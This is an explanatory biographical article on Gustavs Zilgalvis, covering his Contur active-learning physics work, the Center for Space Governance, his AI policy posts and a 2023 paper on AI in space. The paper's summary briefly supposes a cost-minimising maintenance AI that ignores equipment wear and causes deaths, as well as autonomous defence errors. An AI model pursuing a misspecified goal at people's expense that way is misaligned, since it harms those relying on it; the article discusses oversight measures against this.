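# Gustavs Zilgalvis: from particle physics to the Center for Space Governance

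## Education and particle-physics research

Gustavs Zilgalvis is a technology-policy researcher who trained as a physicist. He is known mainly for the Center for Space Governance, a non-profit that researches space policy. He and Bartu Kaleagasi announced it in July 2022 in *Announcing the Center for Space Governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He has also held posts in AI policy and studied international policy at Stanford. With four others, he co-wrote *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence* (Richards, Cernev and colleagues, 2023), a perspective article on AI and space.

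Zilgalvis's two physics papers do not concern space governance, transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Space governance means the laws, rules, norms and institutions that regulate what states, companies and people do in outer space. Long-term space governance covers large-scale settlement and the use of resources beyond Earth, where almost all of humanity's future could lie, according to *Space governance*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do.

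### Schooling and the Cambridge affiliation

The public information about Zilgalvis's education comes from short, similar biographies. According to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, which runs the master's programme he joined, he graduated first in his class from the European School Brussels II and then earned a Bachelor of Science in theoretical physics at University College London (UCL) with first-class honours, the highest grade of British degree. The institute's *Class of 2025* page gives the same two facts, as do the notes to a podcast by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on new technologies. None of these biographies gives the date of the degree.

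*Picking the low-hanging fruit* (Rocamonde, Corpe and colleagues, 2022), a preprint Zilgalvis co-wrote that appeared in February 2022, gives his address as the Department of Pure Mathematics and Mathematical Statistics at the University of Cambridge. No biography of him mentions Cambridge. A funding note in the preprint explains the affiliation of its first author, Juan Rocamonde, who held a fellowship for postgraduate studies at Cambridge, but there is no such note for Zilgalvis. The August 2021 version of a software manual he co-wrote lists him at UCL. A footnote there marks another author as "Now at University of Cambridge", but Zilgalvis's name has no footnote, so his stated address changed at some point in the following six months. An address on a paper can reflect a course of study, a job or a looser arrangement, and it is not evidence of a degree.

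### Contur

Both of his physics papers concern Contur, a program that checks whether a proposed theory of new particles conflicts with existing measurements from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. The Standard Model, the main theory of elementary particles, has agreed with collider data for decades, but it does not explain dark matter or why the universe has so much more matter than antimatter, so theorists have proposed many extensions. A dedicated search for the particles predicted by one extension can take years and covers a handful of theories at most.

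Contur uses existing measurements to test theories that predict new particles. *Testing new physics models with global comparisons to collider measurements* (Buckley, Butterworth and colleagues, 2021), the manual for the first version meant for outside users, describes the method. New particles would usually disturb processes that experimenters have already measured well. If a theory implies a disturbance larger than the measurement's uncertainty, then "we'd already have seen it", and physicists can reject the theory without a new search.

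A user supplies the theory in a standard file format and fixes its free parameters, such as the mass of a new particle or the strength of its interactions. An event generator, by default Herwig, simulates collisions involving the new particles. Another program, Rivet, applies the experimenters' selection rules to the simulated collisions and calculates what the new particles would have added to each published measurement if the theory were true. Contur compares that contribution with the data. It sorts the measurements into groups that do not overlap statistically, keeps the strongest constraint from each group and combines them into a single confidence level for rejecting the theory. Physicists conventionally use two thresholds, 68% and 95%.

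The design favours speed and breadth over precision, as Buckley and colleagues acknowledge. The version they described could only count against a theory. Where nobody had published the Standard Model's prediction for a measurement, Contur assumed that the data matched that prediction exactly, so it would have missed a real signal spread thinly over many measurements. *Constraints On New Theories Using Rivet* (Buckley, Butterworth and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current series, which partly addresses these limitations. The series uses Standard Model predictions by default, can give an indication in favour of a theory, and draws on more than 1,000 measurements from 150 publications.

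Judging by the author list, Zilgalvis seems to have had a junior role in the manual. The list names six people as editors and seven more, including him, as "additional authors". He comes last only because both groups are in alphabetical order.

### The Contur Oracle

A single Contur run tests a theory at only one choice of parameter values. To learn which versions of the theory survive, a physicist tests every point on a grid of possible values. With $n$ values for each of $k$ parameters, the grid has $n^k$ points, so ten values for each of four parameters make $10^4 = 10{,}000$ points. At about an hour each, these take 10,000 hours, or nearly fourteen months on one machine. A computing cluster shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time, which a fifth parameter would multiply by ten. One well-known extension of the Standard Model, the pMSSM, has nineteen parameters. According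 to the abstract of a November 2021 talk, on a conference site of CERN (2021), the existing method is limited to two-dimensional scans.

Much of the computing used to test a whole grid of points is wasted, because many points lie well within regions that the data clearly exclude or clearly allow, and only the boundary between them is of interest. Rocamonde and colleagues wrote the Contur Oracle to find that boundary without testing the whole grid. Zilgalvis is third of the five authors on the Contur Oracle paper, which does not state what each author contributed. The paper shows that his training included applying machine learning to a scientific problem, but it does not address AI policy.

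The method is a form of active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it will learn from next. A run starts with a random sample of grid points, which Contur tests as usual. The Oracle sorts the results into three classes by confidence of exclusion: below 68%, 68–95%, and above 95%. It sets a quarter of the points aside for testing and trains a random forest on the rest.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the parameters, such as whether a particle is heavier than a given mass. Each tree is trained on a different random portion of the data, and the share of trees that choose a class serves as its probability. The forest gives three probabilities for every point on the grid, including points Contur has never tested. The Oracle sends the points where the forest is least certain to Contur, adds the results to its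 sample and retrains the forest. The default settings are 300 trees and 300 new points a round.

The team first tried neural networks, hoping to build one general model for many theories. They abandoned that idea because training examples took too many resources to produce and the theories behaved too differently from one another. Decision trees also suit the problem because a theory's status tends to change abruptly at thresholds where one kind of measurement stops being sensitive and another takes over.

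For uncertainty the Oracle uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes:

$$S = -\sum_{l \in \{0,1,2\}} p(l)\,\log_3 p(l)$$

Here $p(l)$ is the forest's probability for class $l$, and a class with zero probability adds nothing. Taking logarithms in base 3 makes the scale run from 0 to 1 when there are three classes. Suppose the forest gives a point the probabilities 0.95, 0.05 and 0. Then

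$$S = -(0.95\log_3 0.95 + 0.05\log_3 0.05) \approx 0.044 + 0.136 \approx 0.18$$

When the three probabilities are equal, each term is one third and $S = 1$, the maximum. If the trees split evenly between two classes at a point, $S$ is about 0.63 there, so high entropy tends to mark the boundaries.

By default, the Oracle stops once average entropy has fallen to about 0.2 and both precision and recall have reached 0.90, for both the 68% and 95% boundaries. Precision is the share of predicted exclusions that are correct, and recall is the share of true exclusions that the forest correctly predicts. Accuracy alone would be misleading when few points are excluded. If only two points in a hundred are truly excluded, a program that never predicts an exclusion is right 98% of the time but finds neither of them. If a run never meets the thresholds, it continues until it has sampled the entire grid.

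### How well it worked

The Oracle was meant to make it unnecessary to run Contur on every point of a grid. To test it, Rocamonde and colleagues first ran Contur on every point of three large grids, one for each of three quite different theories, so that they had full results to compare against.

| Theory | Grid points | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Dark matter with a new force-carrying particle | 8,100 | 17,600 |
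| Extra Higgs bosons plus dark matter | 7,260 | 12,000 |
| Heavy partners of the known quarks | 3,952 | 17,200 |

The Oracle then worked through each grid, looking up stored results instead of running new simulations. For all three theories, precision and recall over the full grid passed 90% with the first random sample and reached 99% or more after it had checked a fifth of the points. On the Higgs grid, simple interpolation between randomly chosen points needed almost 80% of the grid to match the Oracle's recall.

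These are strong figures, but "correct" here means in agreement with a full Contur scan, so the Oracle would reproduce any errors in Contur. It is also unclear how much the active learning contributed. The Oracle was already above 90% after the first round of 300 points, between 4% and 8% of these grids, before it had chosen any points itself. Most of its performance therefore seems to come from the random forest alone. A random forest trained only on randomly chosen points would have been a fairer comparison than interpolation, but the paper does not report one. There is some indirect evidence that the choice of points matters, since the Oracle needed fewer points when it chose them in smaller batches, which gave it more chances to target the hard cases.

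The more demanding trial was a scan too large to run in full. It used a fuller version of the dark-matter theory with five free parameters, three of them at ten values and two at twenty, which makes 400,000 points and nearly half a million hours of computing. The Oracle met its stopping rules after just over 25,000 points, or 6.3% of the grid, with 90% precision and 92% recall. Because there was no full scan to compare against, these scores come from points set aside for testing. They probably understate the Oracle's performance, because after the first round it selects the points that are hardest to classify. Across the theories they tried, Rocamonde and colleagues report precision and recall of 90–95% with no more than 5–10% of the computing that a full scan needs.

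In the scan, the mass below which the force-carrying particle is excluded depends mainly on how strongly the particle interacts with the lightest family of quarks, which dominate in colliding protons. With all three quark couplings at a mid-range 0.49, the data exclude masses up to about 3,500 GeV at 95% confidence (a proton weighs just under 1 GeV). Lowering the coupling to the lightest family to 0.09 reduces the limit to about 2,000 GeV. Changing the other two couplings moves the limit by at most 500 GeV, unless the coupling to the lightest family is very weak.

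### Publication and later use

Two anonymous referees recommended the paper by Rocamonde and colleagues, in reports that SciPost keeps online. One had almost no criticism. The other asked how the method handled uncertainty and wanted a franker account of its dependence on Rivet, since Contur can use a measurement only if somebody has written a Rivet routine for it. The authors added a section on uncertainty but left automatic estimates to future work. The final text gives the coverage at the time as about 60% of the relevant measurements from ATLAS, 40% from CMS and 7% from LHCb, the three LHC experiments whose data Contur uses.

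The biographies credit Zilgalvis with research in two similarly named journals, and publication records confirm this. The manual by Buckley and colleagues was published in *SciPost Physics Core* on 20 May 2021. The Oracle paper was also submitted to *SciPost Physics Core* but appeared in *SciPost Physics* on 15 July 2022, five days after the announcement of the Center.

The Oracle was added to Contur in version 2.2.0 and is listed among the package's modules on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Other physicists have pursued the same idea with different methods. *Active learning BSM parameter spaces* (2023), from a Paris group, reports large efficiency gains in the search for such boundaries across several theories. *Bayesian active search on parameter space* (Diaz, Cerro and colleagues, 2025) applies a related technique to a possible new particle at 95 GeV. Zilgalvis is not listed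 as an author or credited as a contributor in the 2025 Contur release note.

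## Founding the Center for Space Governance

The earliest AI work listed in Zilgalvis's biographies is a Summer Research Fellowship at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 to study "big-picture questions for human civilization", and it closed on 16 April 2024, according to its website. Fellows spent six weeks leading their own project, usually with a more experienced researcher as mentor, and were expected to produce "a research article or similar", according to the institute's *Summer Research Fellowship* page.

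Zilgalvis took part in 2020, when the pandemic moved the programme online. It ran from 13 July to 24 August, with 27 fellows from about 300 applicants. He was a physics undergraduate when he joined, so he probably finished his UCL degree that year or later. The organisers gave his focus as "various topics in technical AI safety", the engineering work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The Freeman Spogli Institute instead describes the fellowship as "in the governance of artificial intelligence", which would mean laws and institutions, while the Foresight Institute, in its podcast notes, says only that it was "on artificial intelligence".

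The organisers knew what the fellows were working on, so their description is probably right. About half of that year's fellows worked on AI governance and only three on technical safety. The Stanford wording may reflect the programme as a whole. Zilgalvis has no publicly listed paper from the fellowship. His mentor's name isn't public either, and he may not have had one, since three fellows had no formal mentor.

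The organisers hoped to improve the long-term future by changing fellows' career plans and widening their contacts, and did not expect finished research to be the main benefit. Afterwards they counted four fellows who had become more likely to work on problems with long-term implications, but did not name them, so the count does not show whether Zilgalvis was one of them.

### The case for space governance in 2022

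The Center grew out of a small community interested in space and the long-term future. On 14 February 2022, five months before the Center launched, 80,000 Hours published its profile of space governance, written by Fin Moorhouse. Moorhouse was then a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, where his work included research on the governance of outer space, according to his Longview staff biography. It is not known whether he and Zilgalvis met through the institute.

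80,000 Hours has updated the profile since 2022, and some of its figures date from mid-2025. Moorhouse first argues that humanity could be far larger and last far longer if it spread beyond Earth, because Earth will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years, while stars will be able to support life for at least tens of thousands of times longer. Expansion could also go badly, because weapons in space might favour attackers, the greediest settlers might take the most territory, and people under a cruel regime might have nowhere to escape to.

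This makes space governance urgent only if decisions in the next few decades can affect how people govern space much later. Moorhouse describes two ways this might happen. If settlement takes a century or longer, an early founding document might endure, as the US Constitution has while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold. The second way is much faster. Small probes that build copies of themselves could settle a large part of the reachable universe after a brief period of launches, and whoever sent them might fix the settlements' values and institutions for an extraordinarily long time. He thinks this is most likely if advanced AI greatly speeds up technology, and he calls the whole argument "very speculative".

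A more immediate reason is the risk of war on Earth. Military satellites give early warning of missile launches. A country that lost them in a crisis would be much less sure whether it was under attack, and might escalate by mistake. China, India, Russia and the United States are developing weapons that can disable satellites, and governments have not agreed on a treaty to control them. Moorhouse thinks limits on such weapons are easier to agree on before anyone has built or tested one.

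Existing space law also leaves large gaps. The main agreement, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, forbids countries to claim territory in space but doesn't settle whether a company may own what it mines there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have made the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind", but no major spacefaring nation has ratified it. Countries have therefore begun to write their own rules. A 2015 US law, for example, gives American citizens and companies property rights in space resources.

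Moorhouse also suggests that countries may find it easier to agree about the very distant future than about present disputes. A country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive until then, so it has less reason to hold out for such distant gains. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of existing in a thousand years and humanity has a 50% chance. A resource worth 100 units at that date has an expected value of 10 to the country and 50 to humanity. The country gives up little by agreeing to share, and it earns some goodwill. Moorhouse admits that it isn't obvious this works in practice, and a country may easily drop a promise that required little sacrifice to make.

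He also raises several objections to these arguments. Individuals rarely have much influence over international negotiations, and later generations may write better rules if nobody locks in poor ones now. Later decisions might also undo the effects of early work. Transformative AI could well arrive before large-scale settlement and change politics so much that work on AI would be a better use of effort. 80,000 Hours therefore labels space governance "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities.

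The strongest argument for a new organisation was how few people researched space governance from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the far future. Moorhouse estimated that 400–500 people worked directly on space governance, but that fewer than five were doing longtermist research on it. Together they might have amounted to one full-time researcher. One of his suggestions to readers was to start a think tank for this research. He also thanks Kaleagasi, among others, for conversations that guided the profile, so at least one of the Center's founders had discussed the subject with him.

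### The announcement

Kaleagasi and Zilgalvis announced the Center for Space Governance in a post dated 10 July 2022. They described its subject as "current, emerging, and future issues in space policy" and said they wanted to "define and map the field". Their plan for the following months was to write a research agenda on the long-term implications of space governance, building on the 80,000 Hours profile. They also thanked Moorhouse for bringing together "the first EA space community" earlier that year (EA stands for effective altruism, the movement behind the forum) and wrote that several of its members had joined their team.

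No public copy of the agenda has turned up. The list of open questions in Moorhouse's profile is the best available guide to what it might have covered. Moorhouse asks whether auctions or some kind of sharing would be the best way to allocate room in crowded orbits, and whether countries should decide now who may own regions far beyond the solar system. Moorhouse also asks what the Antarctic Treaty and nuclear arms control treaties can teach about avoiding conflict in space, and whether countries will compete to offer space companies the weakest regulation, as some already do for shipping.

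Kaleagasi and Zilgalvis invited people of "all backgrounds and levels of experience" to apply to work with them as research fellows or research affiliates from August to October. They named no funder in the post and asked anyone who wanted to support or advise the Center to get in touch. Kaleagasi made a similar appeal for support in another comment on his forum profile, *Bartu Kaleagasi*.

A reader called Caleb replied that he mainly looked for who was on the core team in announcements from very young organisations, and would be interested to see that added. Kaleagasi answered that he and Zilgalvis were leading the Center and were still "bringing on board our first team members", whose names would go on the website later. This seems to conflict with the post's statement that several people had already joined. Perhaps they had agreed to take part but had no settled roles.

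*Announcing the Space Futures Initiative* (Ezell, Chang and Willner, 2022) introduced a second group on the same forum on 12 September. It too planned research on the long-term future in space, along with education and outreach, and it still considered work on space governance frameworks neglected. In an undated thread, *jordanstone's quick takes*, a commenter welcomed yet another new organisation and called a longtermist body for space governance "sorely needed". One comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that at least one person interested in the subject thought the need was still unmet.

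### Directors, size and locations

Zilgalvis and Bartu Kaleagasi share the title of founding Director. According to his Foresight Institute speaker biography, Kaleagasi has a law degree from UCL and a master's in international affairs from Columbia University, where he held a full scholarship to research space policy and AI governance. He had earlier worked at the space investment firm Seraphim Space and the European Space Agency, and co-founded the AI start-up Autoplay.

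How the two divided the work is not public. Kaleagasi answered the question about staff, but that is little evidence of who did the research. The Org's *Gustavs Zilgalvis*, a page on an organisation-chart site, dates Zilgalvis's directorship from 2022, shows nobody reporting to him and puts the Center at between one and ten employees. The page is only a rough guide, because it contradicts itself at least once, listing a Stanford master's degree while describing his studies there as ongoing. Still, a very small staff fits everything else known about the Center. The directorship was probably not a full-time job throughout, since Zilgalvis held it alongside his Stanford course and other posts, as the Foresight Institute's *Gustavs Zilgalvis* shows.

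Sources give different locations for the Center. Latvia Space's *The Center for Space Governance to Develop a Study*, a notice on a Latvian government site, places it in Washington, D.C. and Brussels. The Org lists New York and San Francisco, while Kaleagasi's profile on a researchers' network, *Bartu Kaleagasi*, lists only Washington. The Center may have moved, or the cities may just reflect where its directors were. Kaleagasi studied in New York, Stanford is near San Francisco, and Zilgalvis went to school in Brussels. No street address or account of an office supports any of the four locations.

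### The Latvian space-law study

The Center's most substantial known project is a study for the Latvian government. The Ministry of Economics, the Ministry of Education and Science, and the State Chancellery's Innovation Laboratory agreed to work with the Center on a national space law. The two ministries are responsible for Latvia's space policy, and the laboratory's job is to bring new methods into policymaking. Latvia Space announced the agreement in an undated notice.

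The Center was to write "an extensive study and report" that would first examine the space laws of selected countries around the world and then use those cases to recommend a law for Latvia. The notice does not name the countries or give a price or a deadline. It also does not mention Zilgalvis, who was one of the Center's two directors, so his part in the study is unknown.

A small country may want such a law because the Outer Space Treaty requires the responsible state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities in space, which is hard to do without rules on who may get a licence and on what terms. Moorhouse suggests in his profile that the national agendas of small countries "could also matter disproportionately", and gives the example of Luxembourg, which intended its law on space resources as a precedent for the rest of the world. The Latvian government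 similarly expected the partnership to serve as a model for the Baltic region and the European Union.

The commission was nevertheless only loosely related to the long-term questions in the launch post. Latvia wanted to help its space industry grow and to support investment. Those are ordinary aims for a government, but they could also draw countries into the competition for weak regulation that Moorhouse asked about. A comparison of national laws could help a government avoid that competition by showing which safeguards other countries keep while still attracting companies, but it could equally show which rules companies like best. Without the report, it is impossible to judge whether the Center's recommendations leaned toward safeguards or toward companies' preferences.

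The notice ends with "More news to follow!", but no finished study, or space law based on one, has turned up in English or Latvian. On 11 September 2025, in researchLatvia's *The Ministry of Education and Science Invites Institutions and Companies* (2025), the ministry asked Latvian companies and scientists for their views on a proposed EU Space Act covering space debris, cybersecurity and a common market for space services. The copy of the ministry's invitation on Latvia Space calls this "a crucial moment to define its approach to licensing space activities". Licensing is usually a central part of a national space law, so Latvia probably did not yet have a complete one. The EU proposal may also have changed what a Latvian law would need to contain. The Center could have delivered its report privately, and the government could have used it in drafting or set it aside.

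Little else is known about the Center's output. The EA Forum's *Center for Space Governance* topic page mentions an official website, but web searches do not find it, and the names of any fellows from the first summer are not public. 80,000 Hours now lists the Center among think tanks that work on space policy. In 2024 both directors gave recorded talks at Foresight Institute events, Kaleagasi on commercial space stations and Zilgalvis on the governance of Mars. No research or events from the Center, or news coverage of it, has been found for 2025 or 2026, and it is unclear whether the Center is still active.

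## AI policy posts and public views on AI and space

While directing the Center, Zilgalvis also studied at Stanford and held posts at research, technology and investment organisations. Most public information about these posts comes from short biographies on the Stanford and Foresight Institute websites. They list employers and titles, usually without dates, and barely describe the work.

### Posts alongside the Center

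Zilgalvis joined the class of 2025 in Stanford's Ford Dorsey Master's in International Policy, which probably started in autumn 2023. He specialised in cyber policy and security, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute. Stanford and the Foresight Institute both call him a candidate for the degree, so their pages do not show whether he completed it.

During the course he was also a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government. In its podcast notes, the Foresight Institute says he held the fellowship in RAND's Global and Emerging Risks Division and specialised in the geopolitical and economic implications of AI. No RAND publication under his name has turned up, but he may have worked on internal or unsigned projects.

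Zilgalvis has also consulted on "Policy Development & Strategy" at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, according to the Foresight Institute. The Org describes this work as brief and dates it to January 2024, but the month is doubtful because the site gives January as the starting month for every post he has held since 2022. These posts include the directorship of the Center, which he and Kaleagasi did not announce until July 2022. If the site fills in January by default when it has only a year, he could have done the consulting at any time in 2024.

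At Stanford, he was a National Security Innovation Scholar at the Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation. According to its *Training and Research* page, the center selects scholars competitively each quarter and gives them stipends and mentoring for independent projects, which range from policy proposals to prototypes. The subject of his project is not public.

He also worked at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in science and national security. Lux was an early investor in the weapons maker Anduril, and in January 2026 it announced a $1.5 billion fund, its largest, according to Bloomberg's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026). Stanford lists him as a "Summer Associate", usually a temporary job for a student, while the Foresight Institute lists him as an "Associate". He may have stayed on after the summer, or someone may have shortened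 the title.

The evidence for a Foresight Institute fellowship is weaker. One of the institute's two profile pages for Zilgalvis has "2025 fellow" in its web address, but the page's text does not mention a fellowship. The institute's participant list for a September 2024 workshop identifies three other people as Foresight fellows and gives Zilgalvis's affiliation as the Center. That would fit a fellowship that began in 2025, but the institute does not describe what he did as a fellow.

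### Differences between the biographies

There are three main versions of his biography. The Freeman Spogli Institute has a short one, probably the earliest, since the only post it lists from his time on the course is the one at the Center. The podcast version accompanies a 2024 talk. A longer version appears on both the Stanford and Foresight websites, with small differences.

| | Short Stanford version | Podcast version | Longer version |
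|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Not listed | Current | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind | Not listed | Not listed | Past |
| Gordian Knot Center | Not listed | Not listed | Current |
| Lux Capital | Not listed | Not listed | Current |
| 2023 paper on AI and space | Listed | Listed | Not listed |

The longer biography is probably the latest. If so, it may omit the RAND fellowship because the fellowship had ended, but it still lists his DeepMind work, which had also ended. Nobody has publicly explained the choice. The biographies do not contradict each other about RAND, since a short biography need not list every past job, but a reader who saw only one version would miss at least one of his AI policy posts.

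None of these pages gives his position in late 2026. Even the longer version calls him a Stanford student, so it probably dates from before the class finished in 2025.

### The 2023 paper

*Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, published in *Frontiers in Space Technologies* in June 2023, is the fullest public statement on AI and space that carries Zilgalvis's name. He is the fourth of its five authors and Kaleagasi is the fifth. The other three worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which researches threats to humanity's survival. Richards and colleagues state that all five made a "substantial, direct, and intellectual contribution", but they don't say who wrote which parts, so the paper's views can be attributed only to the group.

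The paper is a perspective, a type of article that argues a position and need not report new research. The authors argue that space is too large and hostile for people to explore and use on their own, so people will depend heavily on AI. That dependence makes faults and attacks more dangerous. The authors divide human activity in space into three "economies". They group the risks differently, into problems of technical reliability, governance and morality, but most of their examples fit one of the economies.

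The "Earth-for-space" economy consists of equipment on Earth for observing or reaching space, such as telescopes and launch pads. Machine-learning programs can outperform people at finding distant planets in records of stars' changing brightness. Similar methods can help engineers design rocket engines and plan missions. But a program given the wrong goal could be dangerous. If a company set its maintenance system to minimise costs and maximise launches, the system might disregard wear on equipment and cause the deaths of space tourists. Richards and colleagues compare this to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, after seals in a booster rocket failed.

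The "space-for-Earth" economy uses equipment in space to improve life on Earth, mostly through satellites. AI can help satellites avoid debris, which included about 36,500 pieces larger than 10 centimetres when the paper appeared. It can also identify asteroids that might hit Earth and help choose a way to deflect them. But an autonomous defence system untested in practice might make errors in assessing a threat or deflecting an asteroid, and so cause the impact it was meant to prevent.

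Nuclear forces are another concern because the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders rely largely on satellites. New weapons leave leaders less time to decide, which gives governments a reason to automate more of the process. A mistaken reading could then lead to escalation before anyone had time to question it. This adds to the danger of mistaken escalation that Moorhouse described in his 80,000 Hours profile.

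The "space-for-space" economy covers activities that help people live permanently beyond Earth. Some of the AI for it already exists. NASA's Curiosity rover, for example, can choose which rocks on Mars to examine without instructions. Richards and colleagues expect later systems to manage air and water supplies, mine asteroids and eventually make other planets habitable, though they call most of this technology speculative. They imagine a space station where one AI system monitors radiation and another moves a protective shield. If the signal between them failed, everyone on board could be exposed. Robots preparing a planet for people might also destroy any life already there.

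### What the authors recommend

The main proposal is an international standard for AI in space, based on NASA's *Framework for the Ethical Use of AI*. NASA's six principles require AI to be technically robust, explainable, secure, accountable, fair and beneficial to society, but the framework covers only civilian projects. Richards and colleagues want to extend it to military projects and set firm limits on what AI may do by itself. Where a mistake could kill people, as with weapons or life support, they would always require a medium or high level of human intervention. Elsewhere, operators could relax their supervision as a system proved reliable and tighten it again when the system faced an unfamiliar choice.

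They also recommend independent checks of the data behind AI systems, break-in tests by friendly hackers, and war games that include AI. A system in trouble should switch to cautious, fixed rules or ask a person for guidance, and operators should be able to shut it down completely after a serious security breach. A central register would list approved systems and undergo regular independent audits, and an expert board could advise the United Nations committee on outer space. Governments would have to decide who owns an AI system in space and who pays for any damage it does.

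Another recommendation is for regulators to follow an "innovation principle", preferring rules that promote innovation while still meeting their other aims. The authors credit this idea to a 2014 work by a Zilgalvis, probably not Gustavs, who was still an undergraduate in 2020.

Human supervision is the hardest of these proposals to apply in space. Richards and colleagues list communication delays among the difficulties of space travel, and a radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. A landing on Mars can be over before controllers on Earth know it has begun. People on board could intervene, but many missions have no crew. For those, switching to fixed rules is more practical, although the designers would have to anticipate the problem. A complete shutdown could be deadly if the system controlled a station's air supply and had no backup. Richards and colleagues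 accept that human oversight is not a "silver bullet", but they do not say which of their measures would suit which missions.

Rival governments would also find it hard to agree. The paper warns of a race in both AI and space, and proposes national regulation, agreements between allies and eventually cooperation between competitors. But it says little about why a country that expected to win would accept limits on its military systems, or how others could check that it complied.

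### Two talks in 2024

Zilgalvis gave the talk "Space Governance on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence" at a Foresight Institute workshop in Oakland, California, on 20–21 September 2024. Miller (2024), in *Space Futures and Governance Workshop 2024*, summarised most of the presentations but noted that Zilgalvis had not given permission to publish his remarks. The same note replaces the summaries of two other talks. The Foresight Institute's *2024 Space Futures & Governance* (2024) page lists him as a presenter but has no video of his talk. His argument cannot be determined from the title, which links artificial general intelligence to space governance.

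His other talk that year, "The Path to Mars Governance", was at the Foresight Institute's Vision Weekend Europe. The institute released it as a podcast episode, which one directory lists under the misspelt name "Gustavs Zilgavis". The directory's listing contains his biography and a description of the institute, but neither it nor the institute's page for the recording summarises the talk. The two pages therefore don't show, for example, whether he thinks settlers on Mars should govern themselves or remain under the laws of countries on Earth.

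### Would early rules survive transformative AI?

The Center's planned long-term research makes most sense if early decisions last. As Moorhouse acknowledged in his profile, transformative AI seriously challenges that assumption because it might arrive before large-scale settlement. A treaty depends on countries that want it to continue and can put pressure on those that break it. A country or company that AI made far more powerful than all the others could ignore earlier rules. A more hopeful possibility is that governments would use advanced AI to replace the old rules with better ones than anyone can write now.

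Part of Moorhouse's own argument supports the opposite conclusion. If advanced AI made his scenario of rapid settlement by self-copying probes possible, governments might then have very little time to agree on rules before the first launches. An existing treaty, or even a well-developed proposal, could have a large influence simply because nothing else was ready, but only if whoever launched the probes paid attention to it.

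Jonas Vollmer of Polaris Ventures made a similar case at the workshop where Zilgalvis spoke. According to Miller, Vollmer suggested that AGI by 2028 and superintelligence by 2030 could allow large-scale space exploration within decades instead of centuries. He argued that early settlements would be hard to change, so the first decisions about governing them would be crucial.

The research organisation Forethought makes a more specific argument about power. In *How to Make the Future Better*, a 2025 essay, it warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could seize resources in the solar system that nobody owns yet, and so make its advantage permanent. It might not even need to use force, because it could simply outgrow everyone else. The essay mentions a billionfold increase in energy compared with the sunlight that reaches Earth. That figure is about right. At Earth's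 distance from the Sun, $d$, sunlight spreads over a sphere of area $4\pi d^2$, while Earth, with radius $R$, blocks only a disc of area $\pi R^2$. The ratio is

$$\frac{4\pi d^2}{\pi R^2} = 4\left(\frac{d}{R}\right)^2 \approx 4 \times 23{,}500^2 \approx 2.2\ \text{billion}$$

Suppose two countries double their output every year and one is a year ahead. The leader produces twice as much as its rival, but the rival can still catch up by copying the leader's technology. If the leader uses that year to take control of nine-tenths of the solar system's usable energy, though, the rival could later match its technology and still have only a ninth as much energy.

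This is a strong reason to care about who controls resources in space, but it does not show that a rule made today would stop anyone from taking them. A leader that no longer needed other countries' cooperation could break a treaty with few consequences. Rules seem more useful while the leader's advantage is still small. Because the Outer Space Treaty leaves a gap on mining, a company could build a dominant position without clearly breaking international law. If governments had already agreed on a limit, they would have a clear reason to object while they could still act. Much therefore depends on whether the leader pulls ahead over several years or within a few months.

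It also matters whether AGI arrives before or after a large space industry develops. If companies are already mining the Moon or asteroids when AGI arrives, whoever controls the equipment could use AGI to expand very quickly, and today's mining rules would have helped determine who that was. If AGI comes first, there will be less industry to build on, and control of the AI itself will probably matter more. The case for working on space governance now is therefore stronger if AGI is further away.

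Even people who expect early decisions to last may not want governments to divide up space soon. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists "delaying decisions around space governance" among the ways to keep humanity's options open, along with making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. A temporary ban on seizing resources would fit this advice, unlike a permanent division of the solar system. Vollmer's proposal would reserve the solar system for people alive now, but leave most of the space beyond it to procedures that could adapt as human values changed. Forethought says more research is the most important next step for many of its ideas.

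Zilgalvis has not published a view on whether early rules would survive transformative AI. The 2023 paper comes closest, with Richards and colleagues writing that commercial activity and AI are making the existing space treaties less relevant. This suggests that rules can become outdated even without AGI, which lends some support to the objection. Richards and colleagues still call for an urgent effort to create an international standard. They also want people to choose carefully which values they build into AI that "may lay the foundations for human settlements in space", a concern close to Vollmer's. But their standard would govern how people design and supervise AI systems, not who may take resources. They mention AGI only in passing, when they set aside the wider question of whether anyone should develop it.
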